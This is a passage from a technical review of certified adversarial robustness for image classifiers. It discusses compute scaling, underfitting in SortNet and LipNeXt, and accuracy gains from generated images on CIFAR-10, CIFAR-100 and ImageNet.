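Brau and colleagues doubt that data can be scaled up indefinitely. They cite work by Bartoldson and colleagues on training against simulated attacks, which makes networks more robust but does not certify them. The best network used 300 million generated images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to reach 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The trend in those results implies that reaching the expected ceiling of about 90% would take around $10^{30}$ operations, a billion times as many.

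### Where underfitting may remain

Prach and Lampert acknowledge that a network that fits 50,000 images may still be too small for the full range of images that could occur. They claim only that capacity is not the bottleneck for the current amount of data, and they expect larger networks to help once there is far more data.

In the maximum norm, SortNet fits even the training images of CIFAR-10 poorly. With dropout, it classified 53.4% of unaltered test images correctly, and its training accuracy was only 4.2 points higher, at about 58%. Without dropout, training accuracy was about 69%. Part of this shortfall may result from a trade-off with larger margins, but both networks are far from the near-perfect fit that Prach and Lampert achieved in the Euclidean norm. SortNets can approximate any Lipschitz function in the maximum norm, so the cause can't be a limit that holds at every network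 size. The tested networks may have been too small, with 5,120 units per layer for 50,000 images, or training may have failed to find a good solution.

ImageNet may be another case of underfitting, since it has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. LipNeXt was still improving there at a billion parameters, with no sign of the decline seen on CIFAR-10. Generated images also seem to help less, judging by Hu and colleagues' figures for BRONet.

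| Test images | Real images only, certified at 36/255 | With generated images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.6% | 78.3% | 7.7 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.2% | 49.1% | 8.9 points |
| ImageNet | 37.6% | 40.7% | 3.1 points |

If the gain reflects the gap between training and test results, as it did for Altstidl and colleagues, the gap is smaller on ImageNet. This evidence is indirect because the networks and the generated images were not the same for all three datasets. Hu and colleagues report only test results for their own ImageNet models. Certifying the training images too would take one run of the network per image and would show directly whether a model with two billion parameters is still too small or already overfits.
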